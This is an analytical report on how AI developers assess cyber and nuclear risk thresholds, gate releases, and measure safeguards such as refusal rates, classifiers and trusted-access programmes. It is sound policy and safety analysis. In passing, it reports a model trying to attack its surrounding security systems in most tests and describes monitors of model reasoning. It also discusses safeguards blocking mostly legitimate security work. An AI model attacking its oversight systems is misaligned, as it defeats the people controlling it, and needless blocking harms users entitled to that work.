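OpenAI's successes are also a small sample. Its experts supervised "several" evaluations of real targets, and OpenAI describes two in detail. If those were the only two, the true success rate could, by the same reasoning, be as low as 22%, because a model with that rate would succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty. Together with Irregular's seven targets, that makes two successes in nine. If all nine had been equally hard and tested under the same conditions, both successes would have fallen among OpenAI's two only one time in 36, so the two sets of tests probably differed in difficulty or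 conditions.

OpenAI may still have been right to call Astra Critical. The results from OpenAI's experts are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human guidance, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI had to judge that success on a few targets would carry over to others, and Irregular's zero-days make that more plausible. A mistaken Critical finding would also have been the less dangerous mistake, since it would mainly have caused unnecessary delay and restrictions.

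Later evidence supports the finding. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, used a new range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company network whose design had passed a security review. AISI left no deliberate way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test.

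This addresses the other route to the Critical level, carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target given a general goal. Eleven successes out of eleven imply a success rate of at least 76% at the same level of confidence. But all eleven came from one range, so they are better evidence of Astra's reliability there than of how many other networks it could break into. AISI also ran the tests with the cyber safeguards off.

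### An overall judgement of risk

Anthropic now relies less on any single yes-or-no finding. Since it dropped its fixed AI Safety Levels in February 2026, it has estimated the overall danger in its Risk Reports. A model's ability is still important, but the estimate also covers safeguards, who has access and how likely people are to misuse the model.

An overall judgement has an advantage over a threshold when the evidence is uncertain. With a threshold, a developer has to put a model that is 5% likely to be dangerous and one that is 60% likely in the same "cannot rule out" category, or draw another line between them. A developer making an overall judgement can treat the two models differently, and can also take account of a model that falls just short of several thresholds but could do serious harm by combining its abilities.

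An overall judgement of risk is harder to check. In Astra's case, outsiders can compare the evidence with the words "many" and "hardened" and argue about whether OpenAI read them correctly. If a company concludes that overall risk is low, a critic may agree with every test result and still be unable to say where the reasoning went wrong. The company can also offset an alarming result with optimistic assumptions about its safeguards. The quality of an overall judgement therefore depends on the developer's written argument for it.

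### Safety cases

A safety case is a way of writing that argument down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The setting matters because the same model can be acceptable in one and unacceptable in another.

Aviation, railways and nuclear power already use safety cases. For AI, Goemans and colleagues worked out a template in 2024 for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. They call this an inability argument. It has three components: claims about the world, evidence for the claims, and arguments that connect the two. Their main example runs roughly as follows:

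1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. This holds for familiar kinds of attack and for entirely new ones.
3. For familiar attacks, the model does not raise anyone to a higher tier of skill, for instance by letting a non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. The model does badly on test tasks that represent finding and exploiting flaws in such infrastructure.
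5. In automated tests and trials with people, it does not exceed the apprentice's score.

Testers can check the last claim directly, but the first is too broad to test, so two kinds of argument connect them. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, as when the template divides cyber risk into familiar and new attacks, and it works only if the parts cover everything important. Substitution uses something testers can measure, such as a set of hacking exercises, in place of something they can't, such as a real attack. It works only if the exercises represent a real attack well. The template requires the developer to state these assumptions as claims that need their own support.

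Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers instead show that they are monitoring for new attacks, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can respond effectively. This approach suits a model that the developer can withdraw. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once released, so this part of its safety case would have to rely much more on anticipating attacks beforehand.

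The template also includes defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. If a developer used Irregular's seven Elite challenges to argue that Astra couldn't break into hardened systems, one defeater would be that the sample is too small to rule out success rates up to 35%. Another would be that Astra might do better with web access. OpenAI's browser test would be the most serious, because it directly contradicts the claim. A reader of the safety case could see which claim had failed and what depended on it.

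Writing an argument as a chain of claims also shows how quickly doubt adds up. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%, so a developer might feel confident about every step and still have a weak case. Goemans and colleagues don't claim that their template guarantees safety, and they say that some of its claims could be false. They expect even imperfect safety cases to make the reasoning more rigorous and to show people exactly where they disagree.

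Astra is too capable for an inability argument in cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave well even though it could do harm. OpenAI relied on both when it decided to release Astra. It had to show that malicious users could not get dangerous help and that Astra would not carry out a harmful attack on its own initiative. Capability tests alone cannot support either argument.

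In September 2026, OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for them. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. A safety case would have to show that the protections at each stage of a model's life are enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes these protections: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and measures against misuse and misalignment after release.

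Safety cases could fix a weakness in the Astra decision. OpenAI published the threshold, a long list of results and its conclusion, but did not explain how success on a few targets established an ability against "many" systems. A good safety case would state that step as a separate claim, with the evidence for it and the reasons it might be wrong. The safety case would help outsiders much less if OpenAI kept it private, as it does with parts of its Safeguards Report that could help attackers.

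### GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

A threshold decision applies to a particular model, so developers have to repeat the work with every significant update. In September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. So a model can fail a release decision even when its predecessor, which was at the Critical level, passed.

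OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the main cyber tests for GPT-6.2 Astra under the assessment of the Critical level, while in biology OpenAI still has separate tests for High and Critical. The difference reflects how quickly cyber ability has grown. There is no longer much doubt that a leading model is at least High in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of AISI's tests on Zero Energy, so if GPT-6 Astra was correctly placed at Critical, it would be very hard to argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is below that level.

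Google's newest models show why the timing of an assessment matters. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) assesses the model's cyber ability against a CCL, with separate sections on elicitation and independent outside testing. For CBRN and loss of control, it also assesses the model against a second set of levels, called TCLs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to Argon's safety on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model, described as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. A finding that Argon was below a CCL could cover Carbon only if Argon's margin below that level was larger than Carbon's improvement over Argon. Otherwise Carbon would need its own finding, no matter how recently Google had tested Argon.

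## What happens when a model crosses a cyber threshold

Crossing a cyber threshold has rarely delayed a model's release for long. In practice, release gates mostly determine who gets which functions and when. OpenAI released all three GPT-5.6 models while treating them as High, and it released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but about two months later it released a model of similar ability with the hacking functions blocked.

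A developer has several options between cancelling a model and releasing it as it is. It can give the model only to chosen defenders, offer it in two configurations with different safeguards, or release it to everyone with the most dangerous functions blocked. It can also limit what its own staff do with the model, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Holding a model back entirely has usually been a step towards releasing a later one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

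Anthropic has also experimented with reducing the cyber abilities of a model itself, Claude Opus 4.7, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Defenders lose those abilities too, whereas a developer can switch off a filter for users it trusts.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity use only. About 150 organisations had received the model by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

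Anthropic always hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start on finding flaws and gave Anthropic time to build filters for the next model.

### One model in two configurations

Those filters arrived in June with Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 and pass any that concern hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The user sees a notice when this happens. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacks these filters, to the Glasswing partners first.

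The arrangement lets Anthropic argue that Fable 5 adds almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic found that, with the classifiers working, Fable 5 performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8, which was already public. The argument doesn't hold for anyone who gets past the classifiers, because they would have access to the stronger model.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it reported its cyber findings against two tiers of risk from its Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework sets out how Anthropic meets legal obligations in California and the European Union, and is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs people for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed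 Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was "getting closer to Tier 2". It still chose to add safeguards against offensive use.

Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software ships. This is a sensible distinction because defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't, although it does little to stop attacks on open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

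The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Business customers outside the cyber programme can still use the model indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This access is narrower because customers get the model's findings but cannot freely set it hacking tasks.

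### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI controls access to its cyber models through a programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research, including exploit testing.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocks it from creating exploits. Only a small group of "alpha testers" had the full cyber abilities at launch,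 and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue after watching how the model performed with this group.

The difference between the tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The results show how often a model responded, not whether its answer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available through Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused most of the requests, so OpenAI had to train a different version that would answer them.

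Applicants to Daybreak go through identity checks and make legal declarations about how they will use the models. OpenAI also monitors their work, and since September it has required individual users to log in with a hardware security key.

### When safeguards count as sufficient

OpenAI says safeguards for a model like Astra have to cover two dangers. Malicious users could get the model to write exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or to carry out whole attacks. The model could also take harmful, unauthorised actions without being asked.

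To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave each model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face break-in, so the result is good evidence that Astra won't repeat that failure and weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. OpenAI also runs monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop its work automatically.

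OpenAI relies on the model's own refusals, classifiers, and after-the-fact abuse detection to counter misuse. In one test using jailbreaks, which are attempts to get prohibited help despite the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

OpenAI concluded that these protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That standard is no more precise than the capability thresholds, and it doesn't specify what refusal rate would be too low.

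Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful task. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It rates a jailbreak's severity by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

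Outside organisations tested Fable 5.1 before its release.

| Tester | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, software flaws | 24 scenarios | No working exploits |
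| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information on two dual-use queries |

Trajectory Labs produced a working exploit in four sessions, but in each one a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, Fable provided little uplift in those four sessions, though proving this would require a comparison with the weaker model working alone.

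Tests that find nothing leave more room for doubt than they seem to. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If searchers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one about every 334 hours. Ten people working full time would reach that total in less than a week. UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing.

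### Why the decision now depends on safeguards

After OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the decision to release it depended on whether its safeguards would hold, not on more capability tests. If a developer wrongly concludes that safeguards will hold, attackers can use every capability the tests revealed.

A finding about capability also stays valid longer than a finding about safeguards. A finished model won't lose the ability to write exploits, but somebody can discover a new jailbreak the day after release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a reported jailbreak led to US restrictions on Fable 5 in June, and that the version Anthropic restored in July had a new classifier that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". The developer therefore has to keep testing its safeguards for as long as the model is available.

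Any refusal rate below 100% also means less against someone who can keep trying. Suppose every attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past its refusals. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

*1 − 0.915ⁿ*

At that rate, an attacker has a 59% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and a 93% chance after 30. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would reach 93% after only five. By this measure, a persistent attacker needs about six times as many attempts against the improved model, which is useful but doesn't keep the attacker out. To limit the chance of even one success in 100 attempts to 1%, a model would have to refuse about 99.99% of them.

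Real attempts aren't independent, however. The 91.5% refusal rate is an average over many requests, so a few techniques may work nearly every time while most never work. An attacker's odds are much better than 8.5% if he knows one of those few, but he may fail indefinitely if he doesn't. He also has to get past the other layers of protection, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

Monitoring can change the odds more than another few points on the refusal rate. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that OpenAI closes the account. The attacker's chance of getting one prohibited answer before that happens is:

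*0.085 / (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.10) ≈ 48%*

If an attacker needs ten such answers, his chance of getting them all from one account is less than 0.1%. But if he can easily open new accounts and continue where he left off, most of this protection disappears. Checking identities and linking related accounts may matter as much as training the model to refuse. Anthropic now keeps data from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests.

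### The cost in wrongly blocked work

Strict safeguards also block people who mean no harm. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in exactly 5%, and that one session in 10,000 is malicious (another invented figure). Out of a million sessions, the classifiers would interrupt 50,000, and at most 100 of those could be malicious. At least 99.8% of the interrupted sessions would therefore belong to people with no bad intent.

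Cyber safeguards affect security professionals most, since their ordinary work resembles an attack. Many have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The safeguards also interfere with tasks unrelated to hacking, which is why Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The software blogger paddo highlighted this figure from Anthropic's own results in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). He also noted that when attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in Anthropic's tests, they succeeded against the older model that takes over when the safeguards trigger. A safeguard that switches to an older model can therefore leave users more exposed to another kind of misuse.

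OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might stop legitimate work that doesn't look related to cybersecurity, including long-running AI agent tasks. It expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

Developers can block fewer legitimate requests as they improve their filters. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right and people were making similar requests of both models, most of the cyber requests that Fable 5.1 blocked did not need blocking. The ability to loosen filters later is some justification for starting strict, but the stricter filters blocked legitimate users' requests for two months.

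### The case for giving defenders a head start

The argument for trusted access, which OpenAI makes for Daybreak, is that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so attackers can't use any that defenders find and repair first. If attackers will soon have comparable models anyway, giving defenders the strongest model early should leave attackers less to exploit.

About 100 security leaders made a related argument in June, after the US government restricted Fable 5. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports their view that the restriction disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI, filled the gap.

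Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser gives the argument some support. The company has used successive Claude models to find flaws this year, and one of its engineers, Brian Grinstead, said that each round left fewer and subtler ones. He also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding flaws. Repairs use up the flaws that a given model can find, but a stronger model then finds others. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Defenders who scan their software once are therefore protected mainly against attackers using similar models, and they need access to each new model to keep their lead.

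The argument also depends on who gets access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's alpha testers for Astra included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that the company declined to name the organisations. It also reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives OpenAI a commercial interest in which defenders it approves, and outsiders can't check its choices without a list. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, may need the model more than a large security firm but be much less likely to apply.

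Developers partly make up for restricted access to their cyber models by selling the models' results more widely. Claude Security is one example. OpenAI also lets approved partners build its cyber models into services for their own customers, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Smaller organisations can then benefit without being vetted themselves, but the developer has to trust the security of each added partner.

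Slow repairs may be a bigger problem than selection. Finding a flaw protects nobody until maintainers repair it and users install the repair. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in one popular operating-system kernel, each of which could give an intruder extra privileges. At ten repairs a week, the maintainers would need more than 40 weeks. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw, so releasing it can briefly increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it. Early access will work best for software that updates automatically, such as browsers, and worst for old industrial equipment that its owners rarely update.

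Access can leak, too. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), reports that an online group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview between April and June. One blog post is thin evidence for that particular leak, but leaks are likely in any large programme. If 150 organisations each had a 1% chance of losing control of their access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 78%. The developer can shut off a leaked account, so the damage is easier to contain than if someone stole the model itself. Until then, whoever uses the account has a model with many of its safeguards removed.

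### What a few months are worth

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this practice. Their developers cannot monitor users or withdraw a model once it is public, and users can often reverse its refusal training. If an open-weight model soon matches a restricted one, the restriction has only delayed wide access to those capabilities.

Open-weight models appear to be only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 on its cyber ranges. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models AISI tested through most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, which AISI treats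 as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's better-defended ranges. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. This suggests that an open-weight model with similar skill at attacking networks appeared less than eight months after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview. Kimi may still be worse at other tasks, such as writing browser exploits.

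The lower price of open-weight models narrows the gap further. AISI calculated that one attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with either Claude model. Repeated attempts make up for a good deal of unreliability, though they won't help with a step that the cheaper model can't do at all.

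These figures weaken the case for gates but don't eliminate it. Restricting each new model in turn keeps attackers who use public models several months behind approved defenders, as long as open-weight models continue to lag. AISI estimated in February that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, restricted models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven months.

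Restrictions may also lengthen the lag a little. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, which is harder when few people can use the stronger model. Anthropic uses classifiers to try to block distillation because a copy could reach the public without safeguards. But the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, so any effect of restrictions was too small to prevent that.

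The value of the remaining months depends mainly on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Suppose that a new model makes 1,000 flaws findable, and that maintainers and users together close 5% of those still open each month. They will have closed 19% after four months and 30% after seven. If they close 15% a month instead, they will have closed 48% after four months. Tripling the speed of repair here closes far more flaws than three extra months of restriction. A developer that holds back a model without helping anyone repair the flaws it can find has mostly postponed the problem.

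## Why a nuclear threshold is hard to define

Developers can't check a nuclear threshold on a practice network, as they can a cyber one, and governments keep secret most of the facts that would show how much a model helps. It is also less obvious than in cybersecurity that a model could help very much. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. Lack of knowledge stops some people who want to cause nuclear harm.
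2. An AI model can supply knowledge that they couldn't otherwise get.
3. They can get the material and facilities they need.
4. Existing security wouldn't stop the attempt.

If all four hold for some group of attackers, releasing the model makes nuclear harm more likely.

### What nuclear security experts told AI developers

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation. Experts in AI and nuclear security discussed whether AI could help people attack civilian nuclear sites. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarises their conclusions. The workshops did not cover the risks of using AI inside nuclear facilities, or weapons design, which is hard to discuss usefully without classified information.

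The experts repeatedly named two outcomes as the gravest: theft of nuclear material usable in a nuclear device, and facility sabotage that severely harms people and the environment. The Forum concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not learning dangerous facts. It described AI as a possible "accelerant" that would worsen existing threats more than it would create new ones.

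The experts also identified three abilities that could, in theory, weaken existing protections: piecing together scattered public information about a site, planning a complicated attack, and deceiving staff. All three could also help an attacker against infrastructure other than nuclear sites.

These findings are expert opinion, and the Forum calls them preliminary. VCDNP held a meeting and panel in December 2025 under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders can't tell how many experts held a particular view or how strongly others disagreed. The Forum also suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better focus than the capabilities of AI models. That may well be right, but it would shift much of the work from the Forum's members to the people who run the sites.

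### Does lack of knowledge stop anyone?

An attacker trying to build a nuclear weapon may face two hard steps, getting the material and getting the knowledge. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists access to fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, among the "significant physical barriers" to making a weapon. It also describes the necessary information and expertise as significant and classified. A model's knowledge of weapons may therefore be worth worrying about, although even perfect instructions are useless without fissile material.

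Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting fissile material and a 1 in 100 chance of then turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in a million. If a model raises the chance of turning the material into a weapon to 1 in 10, the overall chance rises tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, even though getting the material is still by far the harder step. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths per attempt rises from 0.1 to 1.

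The difficulty of getting nuclear material keeps the absolute risk low, but knowledge isn't necessarily harmless. It may also help someone get the material. The Forum notes that security at nuclear sites depends partly on keeping attackers from learning how each site is protected.

### Would a model add anything?

A sceptic can argue that developers train models largely on public text, so an attacker could find the same information without AI. The most sensitive information about weapons isn't public.

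For nuclear sites, the danger may come from combining public facts. The civilian nuclear industry has long publicly shared a great deal of information about its safety and operations. In the past, people often had to request this information and piece it together by hand. The experts worried that AI could do that work quickly and draw conclusions that no single document contains.

A model that draws new conclusions will also make mistakes. A novice can't easily tell a correct inference about a weapon from a plausible error, and has no safe or secret way to test it. An expert is much better at spotting errors, so the model's mistakes offer less protection against a skilled group or a government.

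### Can the attacker get the material and past the guards?

The third premise is very hard for a small group to satisfy if it wants a nuclear explosive, but much easier for other kinds of nuclear harm. Radioactive material for a dirty bomb is much easier to get than material for a nuclear explosive, and nuclear security follows a "graded approach", in which less dangerous targets get less protection. A saboteur needs access to a facility's critical systems but doesn't need to obtain any material. A government may already have both the material and the facilities.

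The last obstacle is the security at nuclear sites. They use "defence in depth", meaning several independent barriers, so an intruder who gets past one still hasn't reached the target. They also try to detect an attack and delay it long enough for guards to respond.

A series of independent barriers should protect well against a model that helps an attacker with only one of them, and less well against a model that helps a little at every barrier. Suppose a site has five independent barriers and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all five is 1 in 100,000. If a model removes one barrier, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. If it instead doubles the attacker's chance at every barrier, the overall chance rises to 1 in 3,125, even though each barrier still stops 80% of attempts.

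These figures are invented too, and real barriers don't have fixed odds, because site operators can add guards, restrict information or use AI to look for weaknesses themselves. But the example shows why a general accelerant could matter even if it never gives anyone a breakthrough.

On this evidence, the argument is weakest for a small group trying to build a nuclear bomb, because the group would still need fissile material. It is stronger for radiological attacks, which would probably kill far fewer people, and for sabotage, so one threshold can't sensibly cover all three.

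### How secrecy blocks the usual method

Bottleneck assessment starts by finding the step that stops most attackers. In the nuclear case, both that step and a realistic test of it may be secret. The Forum says that companies without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities will struggle to understand how harm could occur, design good tests or set meaningful thresholds. Anthropic considers nuclear weapons risks challenging for a private company to assess alone, so it works with the NNSA on testing and on a classifier for nuclear conversations.

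A developer without access to classified information can write a general threshold, such as "the model can help a novice build a nuclear weapon". But it doesn't know which answers would provide that help, so it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. A more precise threshold would be easier to apply but dangerous to publish, because it could reveal to attackers exactly what they were missing. Public nuclear thresholds will therefore probably stay vague even if developers get that access.

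Developers can get round this problem by consulting experts. OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear experts, chosen for their experience in industry and government, to question a version of its o1 model that hadn't been trained to refuse requests. Such experts can recognise a worrying answer that the developer would miss. But experts who rely on classified knowledge to judge an answer may not be free to explain their judgement, and the developer can't define a threshold without knowing their reasons.

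The Forum chose to study the security of nuclear sites and materials instead of weapons design. This avoids the most closely guarded secrets, but the Forum acknowledges that much information about site security is also sensitive or classified. The approach is still promising because the same planning and hacking skills apply to other infrastructure, so testers could use a harmless stand-in for a nuclear site. The Forum lists tests that need no classified information as future work.

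A government could also set the threshold itself, run the tests in secret, and tell the developer only whether the model had passed. People with the necessary knowledge would then judge the model, but nobody outside the government could check their judgement.

### Where frameworks put nuclear risk

Developers have dealt with the problem by including nuclear weapons in a joint CBRN threshold, treating them as a subject for research, or leaving them out of their thresholds.

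In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together, on a scale from low to critical. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, the 2025 version kept biological and chemical risks among its "tracked" categories but moved nuclear and radiological risks to a "research" category, for dangers that OpenAI was still studying. To decide which risks to prioritise, OpenAI asks whether they are plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. A nuclear attack would be severe, but secrecy makes a model's contribution to one very hard to measure.

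OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its document for regulators, also has a joint CBRN category. But its Tier 2 covers help for novices with "known biological or chemical threats", measured against the tools available in 2021. Tier 3 covers a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat by itself, or one that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". Applying that last phrase to nuclear weapons would be a stretch, because OpenAI's example is a biological agent and an ordinary nuclear bomb isn't novel.

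A model that gave a novice substantial help with a familiar kind of nuclear weapon would therefore fit none of the three tiers. It would still fall under the framework's general definition of severe risk, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. OpenAI explains the gap by saying that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and promises to keep working on threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

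The table compares OpenAI's treatment with that of four other developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all used the joint CBRN label in their 2025 frameworks, and Google still used it in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Developer | Document | Treatment of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Research category |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Included in CBRN, but the upper tiers describe biological and chemical threats |
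| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Joint CBRN category |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | Joint CBRN category |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 | Joint CBRN category |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, 2025 | Joint CBRN thresholds |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 2026 | No nuclear threshold |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 2025 | Included, under a tiered system |

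A joint label at least commits the developer to treating nuclear weapons as a danger, but it can make the testing look broader than it was. Anthropic's 2025 "CBRN evaluations" for Claude Opus 4 used threat models that concentrated on biology and tests that covered subjects such as virology and DNA synthesis. A reader who saw only the label could easily assume that the results were as informative about nuclear weapons as about biology. OpenAI's use of a separate research category is more open about what the company can't yet measure, but the category has no threshold, so no test result can trigger a safeguard.

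### Did Anthropic drop its nuclear threshold?

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, described in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, required stronger safeguards for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic still had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon in May 2025. The February 2026 rewrite kept only the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still covers only those two.

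Anthropic's published assessments follow the same list. The first Risk Report, from February, covers four threats, which Anthropic calls its "most highly prioritized threat models". None of them is nuclear. The August report groups its threats under misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on it. The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological tests and no nuclear section.

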